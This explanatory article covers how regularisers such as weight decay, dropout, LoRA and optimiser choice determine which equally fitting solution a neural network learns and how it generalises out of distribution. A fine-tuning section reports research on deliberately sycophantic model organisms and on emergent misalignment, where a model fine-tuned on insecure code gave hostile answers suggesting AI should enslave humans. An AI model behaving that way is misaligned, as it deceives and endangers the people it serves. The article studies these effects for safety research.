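# Partly understood regularisers and how they affect what trained models generalise

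## How a regulariser chooses between solutions that fit the data equally well

A modern neural network has far more weights, or adjustable numbers, than it needs to reproduce its training examples, so many settings of the weights reproduce them equally well. A regulariser is any part of training that favours some of these settings over others, such as a penalty on large weights, added noise, a rule for when to stop, or a change to the data. Engineers mostly adopt regularisers because they raise average scores on new data of the same kind as the training data. They often don't know how a regulariser affects a model's behaviour on data of a different kind, which is called its out-of-distribution (OOD) behaviour.

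### Loss, penalty and inductive bias

Training starts with a loss, L(w), a number that measures how far the outputs of a model with weights w fall from the right answers on the training examples. An optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, lowers this number in small steps. The basic optimiser is gradient descent, which at each step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same using a random batch of examples at a time. The plainest way to regularise is to have the optimiser minimise a sum instead:

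L(w) + λR(w)

Here R(w) measures some property of the weights other than fit, and λ sets how much that property counts. Common choices for R are the squared L2 norm, w₁² + w₂² + …, and the L1 norm, |w₁| + |w₂| + …. If two sets of weights have the same loss, the sum is lower for the one with the smaller R.

A penalty like this is an explicit regulariser, meaning one that a developer adds on purpose to the loss or the data. An implicit regulariser is a side effect of the optimiser, the step size or the architecture. *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* (Hernández-García and König, 2018) defines "explicit" more narrowly, as covering only techniques whose sole purpose is to limit a model's capacity. It therefore counts data augmentation (training on altered copies of the examples) as implicit, whereas the definition used here makes it explicit because a developer adds it on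 purpose. Inductive bias is a broader term for the tendency of a whole training procedure to reach one solution rather than another that fits the same data.

An implicit regulariser is sometimes equivalent to an explicit one. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) treat the weights at the end of training as if they minimised the training loss L plus an unknown penalty R. At such a minimum the gradients of L and R must cancel, so the researchers fit a candidate R until its gradient cancels that of L. For early stopping (ending training before the loss reaches its minimum), the method recovered the L2-type penalty that theory predicts in simple linear models. For dropout, which switches off random units during training, it found an effective L2 penalty that grows with the dropout rate.

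### A worked example with two features

Suppose a linear model predicts a label y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in every training example x₁ = y and x₂ = 2y. The relation x₁ = y holds everywhere, but x₂ is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in training but not in general. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the familiar example of a cow detector whose training images show cows only on grass. Grass predicts "cow" in those images, but it doesn't help identify a cow on sand.

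On the training data the prediction equals (w₁ + 2w₂)y, so every point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 gives zero loss. Different rules for picking a point on this line give different models. The last column of the table shows each model's prediction for a test input of (1, −2) with true label 1, where the spurious feature has changed sign.

| Rule | Weights (w₁, w₂) | Prediction at (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
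| Smallest L2 norm | (0.2, 0.4) | −0.6 |
| Smallest L1 norm | (0, 0.5) | −1 |
| Smallest L2 distance from a start at (0.5, 0) | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.2 |

The shortest path from the origin to the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 runs in the direction (1, 2), so the weights with the smallest L2 norm have the form (t, 2t). Substituting them into the equation gives 5t = 1, so the weights are (0.2, 0.4). The weights with the smallest L1 norm are (0, 0.5), which use only x₂, because a unit of weight on x₂ changes the prediction twice as much as a unit on x₁. Their L1 norm is 0.5, compared with 1 for using x₁ alone.

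Plain gradient descent with no penalty follows the third rule. Every gradient in this problem is a multiple of (1, 2), so the weights can only move along that direction, and from (0.5, 0) they reach the line at (0.6, 0.2). Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) prove a general version in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*. For linear models with losses of this type, if gradient descent reaches zero loss, it reaches the zero-loss solution nearest its starting point, whatever the step size.

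Only the weights (1, 0) predict the correct value, 1, and none of the three rules selects them. Tuning λ does not help either. With labels of +1 and −1 and mean squared error, the L2-penalised minimum is (1, 2)/(5 + λ). A larger λ shrinks both weights and worsens the fit, but the ratio between them stays at 1 to 2.

If the spurious feature is recorded in different units, so that x₂ = 0.5y, the perfect fits lie on w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1. The smallest L2 norm is now at (0.8, 0.4) and the smallest L1 norm at (1, 0). On the matching test input, (1, −0.5), these solutions predict 0.6 and 1. x₁ now supplies four fifths of the L2 model's output on training data, up from one fifth before the change, and the L1 model gives the spurious feature no weight. The penalties and the information in the data are the same as before, but the new units change which perfect fit has the smallest weights. In a deep network,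 training also determines the scale of the internal features, which is a good reason not to predict a penalty's effect from its formula alone.

### Why validation loss cannot show which solution training reached

Developers usually check a model on validation data, examples that they hold back from training. In the two-feature problem, this check can't distinguish between the points on the line. The validation examples come from the same source as the training examples, so x₂ = 2y holds for them too, and every point on the line again has zero error.

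D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many models with equally good held-out scores. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photos, changing only the random seed. On ordinary ImageNet validation images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's validation accuracy was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated images.

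The same group found that models varied similarly in how much they relied on a gender stereotype. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. Scores on the task ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90, but the correlation between a model's gender associations for professions and the share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the random seeds.

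For language models there is also a purely mathematical reason. The expected loss weights each piece of text by how often it occurs, so it places no constraint on the model's behaviour on text that never occurs. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a small transformer (the architecture behind current language models) on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. When they gave it openings that break this pattern, such as "abaa", it still balanced the two letters 43.7% of the time. They then trained two further models with an extra loss term, one to encourage balancing and the other to discourage it. These reached the same minimal test loss but balanced the letters at very different rates.

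A test that breaks the correlation can tell such models apart. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a way to train many models with similar in-domain scores but different out-of-distribution behaviour. However, it warns that one of these models may do well on a given out-of-distribution test by accident and fail on the next.

### The optimiser as a source of inductive bias

People usually compare optimisers by speed. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that this habit comes from convex problems, where every route leads to the same lowest value. A neural network's loss has many minima, and different optimisers can reach different ones, producing models that differ in kind. In one illustration, small networks learned three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task in sequence. Those trained with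 Shampoo, an optimiser that accounts for interactions between weights, forgot less of the earlier tasks than those trained with SGD or AdamW, the usual default for language models. The Shampoo networks' internal representations also occupied fewer dimensions. The paper presents this as a thought experiment more than a finding, and the networks were tiny, but it does show optimisers differing in something other than speed.

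Even in the toy problem, the solution depends on the optimiser. Gunasekar and colleagues use the same data, x = (1, 2) with y = 1. Starting from (1, 1), gradient descent reaches (0.6, 0.2). Mirror descent, a related method that measures distance differently, reaches (0.5, 0.25) with their entropy-based distance. With natural gradient descent, which rescales each step according to the current weights, the end point also depends on the step size. A setting that a developer picks for convenience can therefore affect how much the model relies on the spurious feature.

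Researchers currently disagree about Muon, a fast optimiser that several developers of large language models now use. It treats each layer's update as a matrix, splits it into independent directions, and gives them all equal strength. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) argue in *To Use or not to Use Muon* that this speed has a drawback. In simple linear networks, gradient descent learns the strongest pattern first and then the others one by one, while a simplified Muon learns them all at once.

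They tested the consequences on images of digits, adding to each image a single bright pixel whose position also indicated the label. The SGD-trained network relied more on the digit, and the Muon-trained network relied more on the pixel. When they made the pixel brighter, the ranking reversed, and the Muon-trained network was more accurate on digits alone. As in the two-feature example, rescaling a feature changed which optimiser did better, this time in a real network.

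Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view of Muon in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*. Across image classifiers and language models of up to 354 million parameters, their Muon-trained models coped better with corrupted inputs and adapted better to new tasks than models trained with Adam, AdamW's predecessor. The two papers probably conflict less than their titles suggest. Having learned several features helps when corruption damages many at once, but a misleading pixel hurts a model because the model has learned it. Neither result shows which optimiser is safer in general, and there may be no general answer.

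### What "partly understood" means

There are three separate questions about any regulariser: how it changes the objective or the update, which behaviour it favours, and why. All three have exact answers for the L1 penalty in the two-feature problem. The penalty adds |w₁| + |w₂| to the loss, and it favours reliance on the feature with the larger scale because that feature needs less weight to produce the same output.

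Few practical regularisers are fully understood. A regulariser is partly understood when we know fully what it does to the objective or the update, but the behaviour it favours and the reason are unknown, or known only in some settings. Dropout is an example. Its procedure can be written in a line, yet Hernández-García and König still described how it improves generalisation as an open question, and the estimate by Rudoler and colleagues gives part of an answer. Muon is another example. Its update rule is exactly specified, but the behaviour it favours depends on the data, and the mathematical explanation covers only simplified networks.

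### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

In language models, the choice between solutions matters most during fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general text predictor into a product or adapts it to a job. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies prompts with target responses and trains the model to predict those responses word by word. Many researchers do this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to save memory and computing time. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, a LoRA of rank 32 trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. It also rules out every change of higher rank, so it is an implicit regulariser even when researchers don't intend to regularise.

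Researchers also use SFT to build model organisms, models they deliberately train to show a known fault so they can study it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a set of these, all made with rank-32 LoRA and some dropout. One is sycophantic, meaning it tells users what they want to hear, and about 20 training examples were enough to produce this fault in the smaller models. Any finding from such organisms reflects the inductive bias of the recipe used to train them.

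Jan Betley and colleagues unexpectedly found the best-known fault of this kind when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press summary of their paper in Nature, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Some answers suggested that AI should enslave humans. The group named the effect emergent misalignment (EM), meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful dataset. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which reviews the experiment, notes that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the data presented as educational, so insecure code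 alone was not enough to cause it.

EM has the same structure as the two-feature problem. Two models would fit the 6,000 examples equally well: one that writes insecure code but otherwise behaves well, and one that is harmful in general. Something in the training procedure or the starting model favoured the generally harmful model.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, later fine-tuned models on harmful data from twelve combinations of topic (medicine, finance, sport) and task (advice, tutoring, critique, summarising). Misalignment carried over more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same topic. This partly shows which behaviour training favours, but not why.

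### Why the choice matters for safety

A developer concerned with safety needs to know how a model will behave in situations the training data did not cover, and low loss is poor evidence of that. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can perform equally well in training while computing their outputs in different ways, so standard testing alone cannot show that a model is safe.

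They add the more worrying possibility that training prefers a harmful solution even when the intended one fits better. Their argument comes from Bayesian statistics, where the more probable solution after n examples is roughly the one with the lower value of n × loss + c × log n, with c a measure of complexity. If a harmful shortcut has a loss 0.01 higher than the intended solution but a c that is lower by 10, the shortcut remains more probable until n reaches about 9,100. They acknowledge that applying this formula to gradient-based training of large models is a hypothesis.

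Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose testing for the problem directly. In their scheme, a developer writes down many separate requirements, each with its own loss, data and passing threshold, then trains on some and holds others back. In the two-feature problem, one held-back requirement could be accuracy when the spurious feature changes sign, which the smallest-norm solutions would fail.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also calculate how much data such evidence requires. Their simplest estimator compares average violations on the training requirements with those on the wider population, on a scale from 0 to 1. Estimating the true gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 3,506 fresh requirements and about 70,000 test examples. A more elaborate estimator needs fewer examples. With either estimator, the guarantee applies only to the population of requirements from which the developer samples.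 Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose requirements that capture what people actually want.

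## Weight decay and the rule a small transformer learns

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In addition to making its usual update, the optimiser multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. In plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding a squared L2 penalty to the loss. In small transformers, weight decay can change which rule a model applies to inputs unlike its training data.

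### The bracket experiment

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules label all the training data correctly. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones as the string is read from the left.

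Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. The out-of-distribution test used 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order, so each string satisfied one rule but not the other.

| String | Kind of data | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | Training | True | True | True |
| `((()` | Training | False | False | True |
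| `())(()` | OOD test | True | False | True |
| `))((` | OOD test | True | False | False |

The string `())(()` has three brackets of each kind, but it breaks the nesting rule because the third bracket closes nothing. The last column shows a cruder rule that some models used, which is to answer "true" if the first bracket is an opening one.

The models had one, two or three layers and between 53,000 and 153,000 weights. Weight decay was 0, 0.001 or 0.01. The researchers trained 15 models for each combination of settings, using five random initialisations and three orderings of the data. They trained each model by making five passes through 200,000 different strings, and all 270 models reached at least 99% validation accuracy.

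### What weight decay changed

Li and colleagues scored answers on the out-of-distribution test strings against the nesting rule. A model that follows nesting scores 100% and a model that counts scores 0%. A model that checks only the first bracket scores about 55%, because that share of the strings begins with a closing bracket.

| Layers | Without decay | With decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 30 models used the first symbol; the rest counted | All 60 models counted |
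| 2 | Most leaned towards nesting, with widely spread scores | Stronger preference for nesting; at 0.01, every model favoured it |
| 3 | Widely spread scores | Stronger preference for counting |

The 18 first-symbol models can't have used that rule on ordinary strings, because it accepts about half of the false ones and would have limited them to roughly 75% validation accuracy. They had learned something more accurate for familiar strings but relied on the first bracket for unfamiliar ones.

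Among deeper models, weight decay favoured the nesting rule in those with two layers but the counting rule in those with three. These labels are approximate, as only three of the 270 models rejected every test string. Changing only the initialisation or the data order could move a model's OOD accuracy by more than 90 percentage points, so a rule that few seeds produce would be easy to miss.

### Leftover circuits

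Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol models contain a leftover, or "vestigial", circuit. A circuit is a group of weights that carry out one computation. This one checks the first bracket, which gets many answers right early in training. Later the model learns a better method, which overrides the old circuit on familiar strings. The training data contains no balanced strings in an invalid order, so training doesn't ensure that the override works on them.

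The results fit this account. All 18 first-symbol models were trained without weight decay, and earlier research suggested that decay removes circuits a network no longer needs. Many of the one-layer models that ended up counting also had OOD accuracy near 55% for a period during training, so they may have used the first symbol for a while and then stopped.

This evidence is indirect because the researchers could check answers to individual strings at only five saved points in each run. Some of those periods may therefore reflect a different heuristic with the same accuracy. Two- and three-layer models also passed through accuracies near 55%, but they were not using the first symbol at the saved points.

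Weight decay may also be too slow to work in the simplest way, by gradually erasing weights that no longer help reduce the loss. The learning rate was 0.0001, so a decay of 0.01 shrinks an unused weight by one part in a million per step. A run covered a million strings, so even with one string per step, the weight would keep more than a third of its size. This assumes that the optimiser applies decay separately from the gradient, as AdamW does. In that case, decay probably acts earlier, by influencing which circuits grow. If decay enters through the gradient, Adam rescales it along with the rest of the gradient, and unused weights can shrink much faster.

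Weight decay also doesn't remove everything that interferes with a rule. Li and colleagues could often predict a model's rule from its attention patterns, but they found that one type of attention head worked against nesting even though it was common in nesting models. When they disabled attention patterns in models with these heads, the models followed the nesting rule more closely. Yet the heads were more common in models trained with decay.

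### Grokking

When models trained on bracket sequences learned the nesting rule, they often did so long after they had fit the training data. This resembles grokking, in which a model first memorises the training examples and only later generalises from them.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first described the effect in small transformers that learned arithmetic tables. A typical task was division modulo 97, which is like arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours. The network was trained on half of the table and had to fill in the rest. It got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps, but needed almost a million steps to do as well on the missing ones.

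"Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" compares ways of making networks generalise from less data, using a table of permutations. Weight decay worked best, needing less than half as many examples as most of the alternatives. Decay towards the initial weights also helped, but less than decay towards zero. The paper concludes that small weights suit these tasks, but that this explains only part of the benefit of weight decay. The well-known million-step run used no weight decay, to show how late generalisation can begin.

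### When decay overrides the training labels

In the bracket task, weight decay selects between rules that fit the data equally well. Stronger decay can make a network fit the training data less closely. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on half of the addition table modulo 97, after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones.

Without weight decay, the network memorised the wrong answers and still got nearly every unseen sum right. With a decay of 5, it gave the true answer for some of the mislabelled sums. With a decay of 15, it gave the true answer for almost all of them, so its accuracy on the training labels fell to about 65% while its test accuracy stayed at 100%. With a decay of 20, it learned to add and then lost the ability as its weights shrank towards zero.

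Doshi and colleagues saw this change inside the network. The weights of neurons that contribute to addition repeat in a regular wave, while those of neurons that memorise do not. When the researchers removed the irregular neurons from a network trained without weight decay, it stopped giving the wrong answers it had memorised but could still add. Training with strong decay left almost no irregular neurons.

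This is useful when the unusual labels are mistakes. However, the training data doesn't mark which labels are wrong, and a rare but correct exception breaks the pattern just as a mistake does. Decay strong enough to remove errors could probably remove genuine exceptions too.

These decay values can't be compared directly with those in the bracket experiment. The learning rate here was 0.01, so a decay of 15 shrank every weight by 15% at each step.

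### Whether grokking needs weight decay

One explanation of grokking relies on weight decay. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves that, under certain smoothness conditions, training with very weak decay has two phases. At first the weights follow almost the same path as they would without decay, until they fit the data. After a time proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the decay strength, decay starts to move them slowly through the solutions that fit equally well, towards smaller weights.

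The theorem does not guarantee that the second phase improves the model. In the two-feature problem, weak decay would move the weights along the line of perfect fits from gradient descent's solution, (0.6, 0.2), to (0.2, 0.4), where the model relies more on the spurious feature. The same drift produces grokking in arithmetic, but here it makes OOD prediction worse.

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tests how the grokking delay depends on weight decay, using ten runs at each setting of a modulo-97 task.

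| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average steps to grok |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – |

Raising the decay tenfold, from 0.1 to 1.0, made grokking about six times faster, which is roughly what the theory predicts. The useful range differs greatly between experiments, though. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks learning addition modulo 31 with Adam grokked in every run with decay of up to 0.003. At 0.01, which was too weak in the earlier experiment, they could no longer fit the training data. The difference between Adam and AdamW described above may be one reason. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) also predicts that the two ways of applying decay affect the delay differently.

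Decay is not strictly necessary, as the original million-step run showed. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) reports that a small network learned modular addition without decay when given 80% of the table. It is harder to explain why decay makes such a difference when data is scarce.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that rounding error is part of the explanation. A classifier gives each possible answer a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities using exponentials. Once the classifier gets every training example right, the easiest way to lower the loss further is to scale up all the scores, which leaves its answers unchanged. When the correct answer's score leads the others by about 17, the other exponentials are too small to change the total when added to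 the correct answer's exponential in standard 32-bit arithmetic. The computed loss for that example is then exactly zero, and the correct answer no longer provides a learning signal.

When Prieto and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that grows more slowly, networks grokked without weight decay, even though their weights kept growing. So decay may help in these tasks partly by keeping the scores small enough for learning to continue, an effect unrelated to any bias towards better rules.

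Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, prove that grokking can occur without weight decay in a simplified model. In their data, one useful feature determines the label but has a small scale ε, and d random features happen to help fit the n training examples. The model fits the training data quickly with the random features and learns the useful one slowly.

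In this model, too much decay can prevent the network from ever learning the useful feature. When the random features number well below n, the useful feature's final contribution to the output is approximately

1 − λ / (ε(1 − d/n))

or zero if this is negative. A contribution of 1 would be a perfect prediction. With 400 examples, 360 random features and ε = 0.01, a decay of 0.0001 leaves a contribution of 0.9, while a decay of 0.001 leaves none. A small-scale feature needs large weights to affect the output, and decay makes those weights expensive, however reliable the feature is.

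### Effects that remain after decay stops

*Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2025) shows that the influence of weight decay can persist after developers set its strength to zero during training. The paper's theory uses mirror flow, the continuous-time version of the mirror descent method mentioned earlier.

The simplest case is a linear model in which each coefficient x is the product of two trained weights, m and w. The loss depends only on this product, so many pairs of weights give the same loss. Without weight decay, gradient descent with small enough steps leaves the difference m² − w² unchanged. Weight decay multiplies this difference by e^(−2A), where A is the total decay applied so far. Once decay stops, the difference stays at its reduced value.

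The difference m² − w² affects which solution training reaches. For linear regression with several perfect fits, Jacobs and colleagues prove that if a model reaches a perfect fit after decay stops, it will be the fit that minimises a particular penalty. This penalty behaves like the squared L2 norm if m² − w² is still large compared with the coefficients, and like the L1 norm if it has become small. A total decay of 1 cuts the difference to about 14% of its starting value, which moves the model towards the fit with the smallest L1 norm for the rest of training.

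In the two-feature problem, a model of this kind that starts with both coefficients at zero could move under weight decay from near (0.2, 0.4) towards (0, 0.5), and so rely entirely on the spurious feature. If the spurious feature were measured in the other units, the same period of decay would move the model from near (0.8, 0.4) towards (1, 0), the correct solution.

Jacobs and colleagues also tried switching decay off in real networks, where the theory's assumptions don't strictly hold. When they fine-tuned an image transformer for 300 epochs (passes through the data) and stopped decay halfway, validation accuracy could be more than 1% higher than with constant decay at a similar level of sparsity. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, also did better on test data when they fine-tuned it with LoRA and stopped decay partway. These experiments measured accuracy on familiar kinds of data,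 so the effect on OOD behaviour is unknown. Still, when a developer compares two models that both finished training without decay, its use earlier in training may matter.

### Does weight decay favour the simplest rule?

Many explanations of weight decay assume that small weights mean simple rules. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) goes further in its title, equating the minimum size of a network's weights with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

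The bracket experiment is evidence against any account in which a rule's simplicity depends only on the rule. If counting were simpler in every model, decay should have favoured it at every depth, but it favoured nesting in two-layer models. Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simplest depends on the model's settings. Decay may still favour the simpler rule if nesting needs smaller weights than counting in a two-layer transformer. Showing this would require measuring the smallest weights that implement each rule at each depth, because otherwise "simplest" would only mean the rule that decay selected.

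Checking only the first bracket is the simplest of the three rules to describe, yet it disappeared with weight decay. This rule could not fit the training data by itself, so a model that used it also needed a second method for ordinary strings, whereas a model could fit the data by counting alone.

The squared L2 norm measures only one of several forms of simplicity. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, studied linear problems whose correct solution uses only a few of many inputs. An L1 penalty produced grokking, but an L2 penalty alone did not lead to the correct solution, whatever the scale of the initial weights. Deeper linear networks reached such solutions without any explicit penalty. On modular addition, networks trained with an L1 penalty generalised while their L2 norm increased, so a falling L2 norm is not a reliable sign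 that a network has learned the right rule.

Even a procedure that favoured the simplest rule might not favour the intended one. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, which leads to a trade-off between fit and complexity much like the one Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe. They add that more data can justify replacing a simple shortcut with a complex and more reliable feature, but can also justify a complex feature that is unreliable in new environments.

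I would therefore limit the claim to this: weight decay favours solutions that a given network can implement with small weights.

### What toy tasks can show about large models

Small experiments are well suited to disproving general claims. The bracket models, for example, show that weight decay doesn't always favour the same rule. Researchers could show this because they knew the candidate rules in advance and could train hundreds of models. Neither is usually possible with a large language model.

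These experiments provide much weaker evidence about which rule weight decay would favour in a large model. Its effect reversed between two and three layers, so the results give little basis for extrapolating to models with dozens. Li and colleagues also note that random variation and individual attention heads matter less as models grow.

In their second experiment, they analysed 79 transformers, each with about 19 million weights, trained to turn English statements into questions. One rule for doing this moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and another moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules agreed on all the training sentences. Some models learned one rule and some learned the other, although the models differed essentially only in their random seeds. None of the 79 used weight decay, so its effect on that split remains untested.

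## Weight decay in language model pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large collection of text. Developers nearly always use weight decay at this stage, and *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives λ = 0.1 as the typical value. The toy transformers that learned arithmetic trained on the same examples many times, but a large language model often trains on each text only once. Memorisation is then less of a problem, and researchers disagree about what decay does instead.

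### The AdamW update

At every step, AdamW changes each weight w in two ways:

w′ = w − η · m / (√v + ε)

w_new = w′ − ηλw

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v gives every weight a step of roughly the same size, whether its gradients are large or small. The second line applies the weight decay.

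Weight decay shrinks the weights at every step, so the contribution of each update fades. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, show that the weights are a moving average of past updates, with a memory of about 1/(ηλ) steps. After that many steps, an update keeps about 37% of its size. At a learning rate η of 0.0003, the memory is about 33,000 steps for a weight decay λ of 0.1 and 3,300 steps for λ = 1. These figures assume a constant learning rate, but developers usually lower it late in training, which lengthens the memory.

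A memory of 33,000 steps covers a larger fraction of a short run than of a long one. Wang and Aitchison found that, in image classifiers and a small language model, the best memory stayed roughly constant when they measured it in passes through the data. A larger dataset means more steps per pass, so the best λ falls as the dataset grows.

### Step size and numerical stability

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) argue in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* that weight decay does not work as a classical regulariser, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters (weights) on web text. Even without decay, its loss on new text was almost the same as on the training text, so there was little overfitting to prevent. Decay of 0.1 or 0.3 still lowered the final training loss.

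One explanation is that decay changes the effective learning rate. AdamW's steps are about the same size however large the weights are, so if the weights are half as large, each step changes them about twice as much relative to their size. Decay keeps the weights small, which keeps these relative changes large.

To test this, D'Angelo and colleagues trained a model without decay but adjusted its learning rate throughout so that the ratio of learning rate to weight size matched that of a run with decay. The two runs had the same loss curve. This is causal evidence because they changed the proposed cause directly and reproduced the effect without decay.

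The match held only in 32-bit arithmetic. Large models usually train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that stores the fractional part of a number with 7 bits instead of 23, and the adjusted runs diverged in this format. In a separate experiment with longer passages and a learning rate of 0.001, every bfloat16 run without weight decay diverged, while weight decay kept training stable. A lower learning rate also prevented divergence, but it slowed training.

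The experiment is limited because it used a small model and compared loss curves, which can't show whether both procedures reach the same solution. Decay could still be a regulariser in the broad sense used here, even if it doesn't reduce overfitting.

### Lower-rank attention

A second account concerns attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each token's representation draws on other tokens. Each attention head calculates this from the product of its query and key matrices. The product of its value and projection matrices determines what information passes between tokens. Weight decay shrinks each matrix separately, but these matrices affect the model's output only through their products.

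An L2 penalty on two factors acts as an L1 penalty on their product, as in the linear model of Jacobs and colleagues. If a × b must equal s, the smallest possible value of ½(a² + b²) is |s|, reached when a and b have the same size.

*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) proves the equivalent result for matrices. When two matrices are multiplied together, weight decay on both penalises the sum of the product's singular values, which measure the strengths of its independent directions. This can remove weak directions completely, which lowers the rank (the number of directions that remain). In the paper's simplest linear model, a penalty of 0.3 turns strengths of 1, 0.6 and 0.2 into 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The same penalty on a single matrix would divide all three by 1.3 and remove none. The argument also applies to weight decay during LoRA fine-tuning,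 which trains a product of two matrices.

Kobayashi and colleagues then trained language models of 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, varying decay only in the attention layers. Stronger decay produced lower rank, which is evidence that decay causes the reduction. The evidence that lower rank affects performance is weaker. With decay fixed at 0.1 in the other layers, perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) was 11.72 without attention decay, 11.67 at 0.1 and 11.70 at 0.25. Changing decay in the other layers changed perplexity more.

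They also examined the published weights of Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. The sizes of the paired matrices were balanced nearly as the theory predicts. This evidence is correlational because there was no matching Llama 2 trained without weight decay.

Weight decay may lower the rank of attention matrices only slightly at the usual setting of 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that this setting left the attention matrices of a larger, more modern model close to full rank. Decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but had little effect on the value-projection product.

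### Training on repeated data

Overfitting becomes a problem again when developers run short of text and repeat it. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, tested weight decay with and without repeated text, using standard language models with 1 billion parameters. Weight decay brought no benefit when a model was trained on 96 billion tokens once, and the model learned faster without it. But when a model was trained on 1 billion tokens 96 times, removing weight decay badly worsened its validation loss.

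The best weight decay for repeated data can be far above the usual 0.1. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on only 200 million tokens and tuned the decay, learning rate and number of passes together. The best decay was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion. With tuned decay, each increase in size lowered the loss, whereas with ordinary decay the largest model did worse than the next largest. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also found that the best decay increases with repetition, up to 1.6 in a model with 30 million parameters.

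Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, changed only the decay, comparing 0.1 with 1.0 across models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters and up to 16 passes. In the simplest version of their formula, repetition raises the loss by

P × R × N / U

where R is the number of passes after the first, N is the number of parameters, U is the number of distinct tokens, and P measures how readily the model overfits. Raising decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%. For a model with twice as many parameters as distinct tokens, five extra passes would add 10P to the loss, so this is a large saving.

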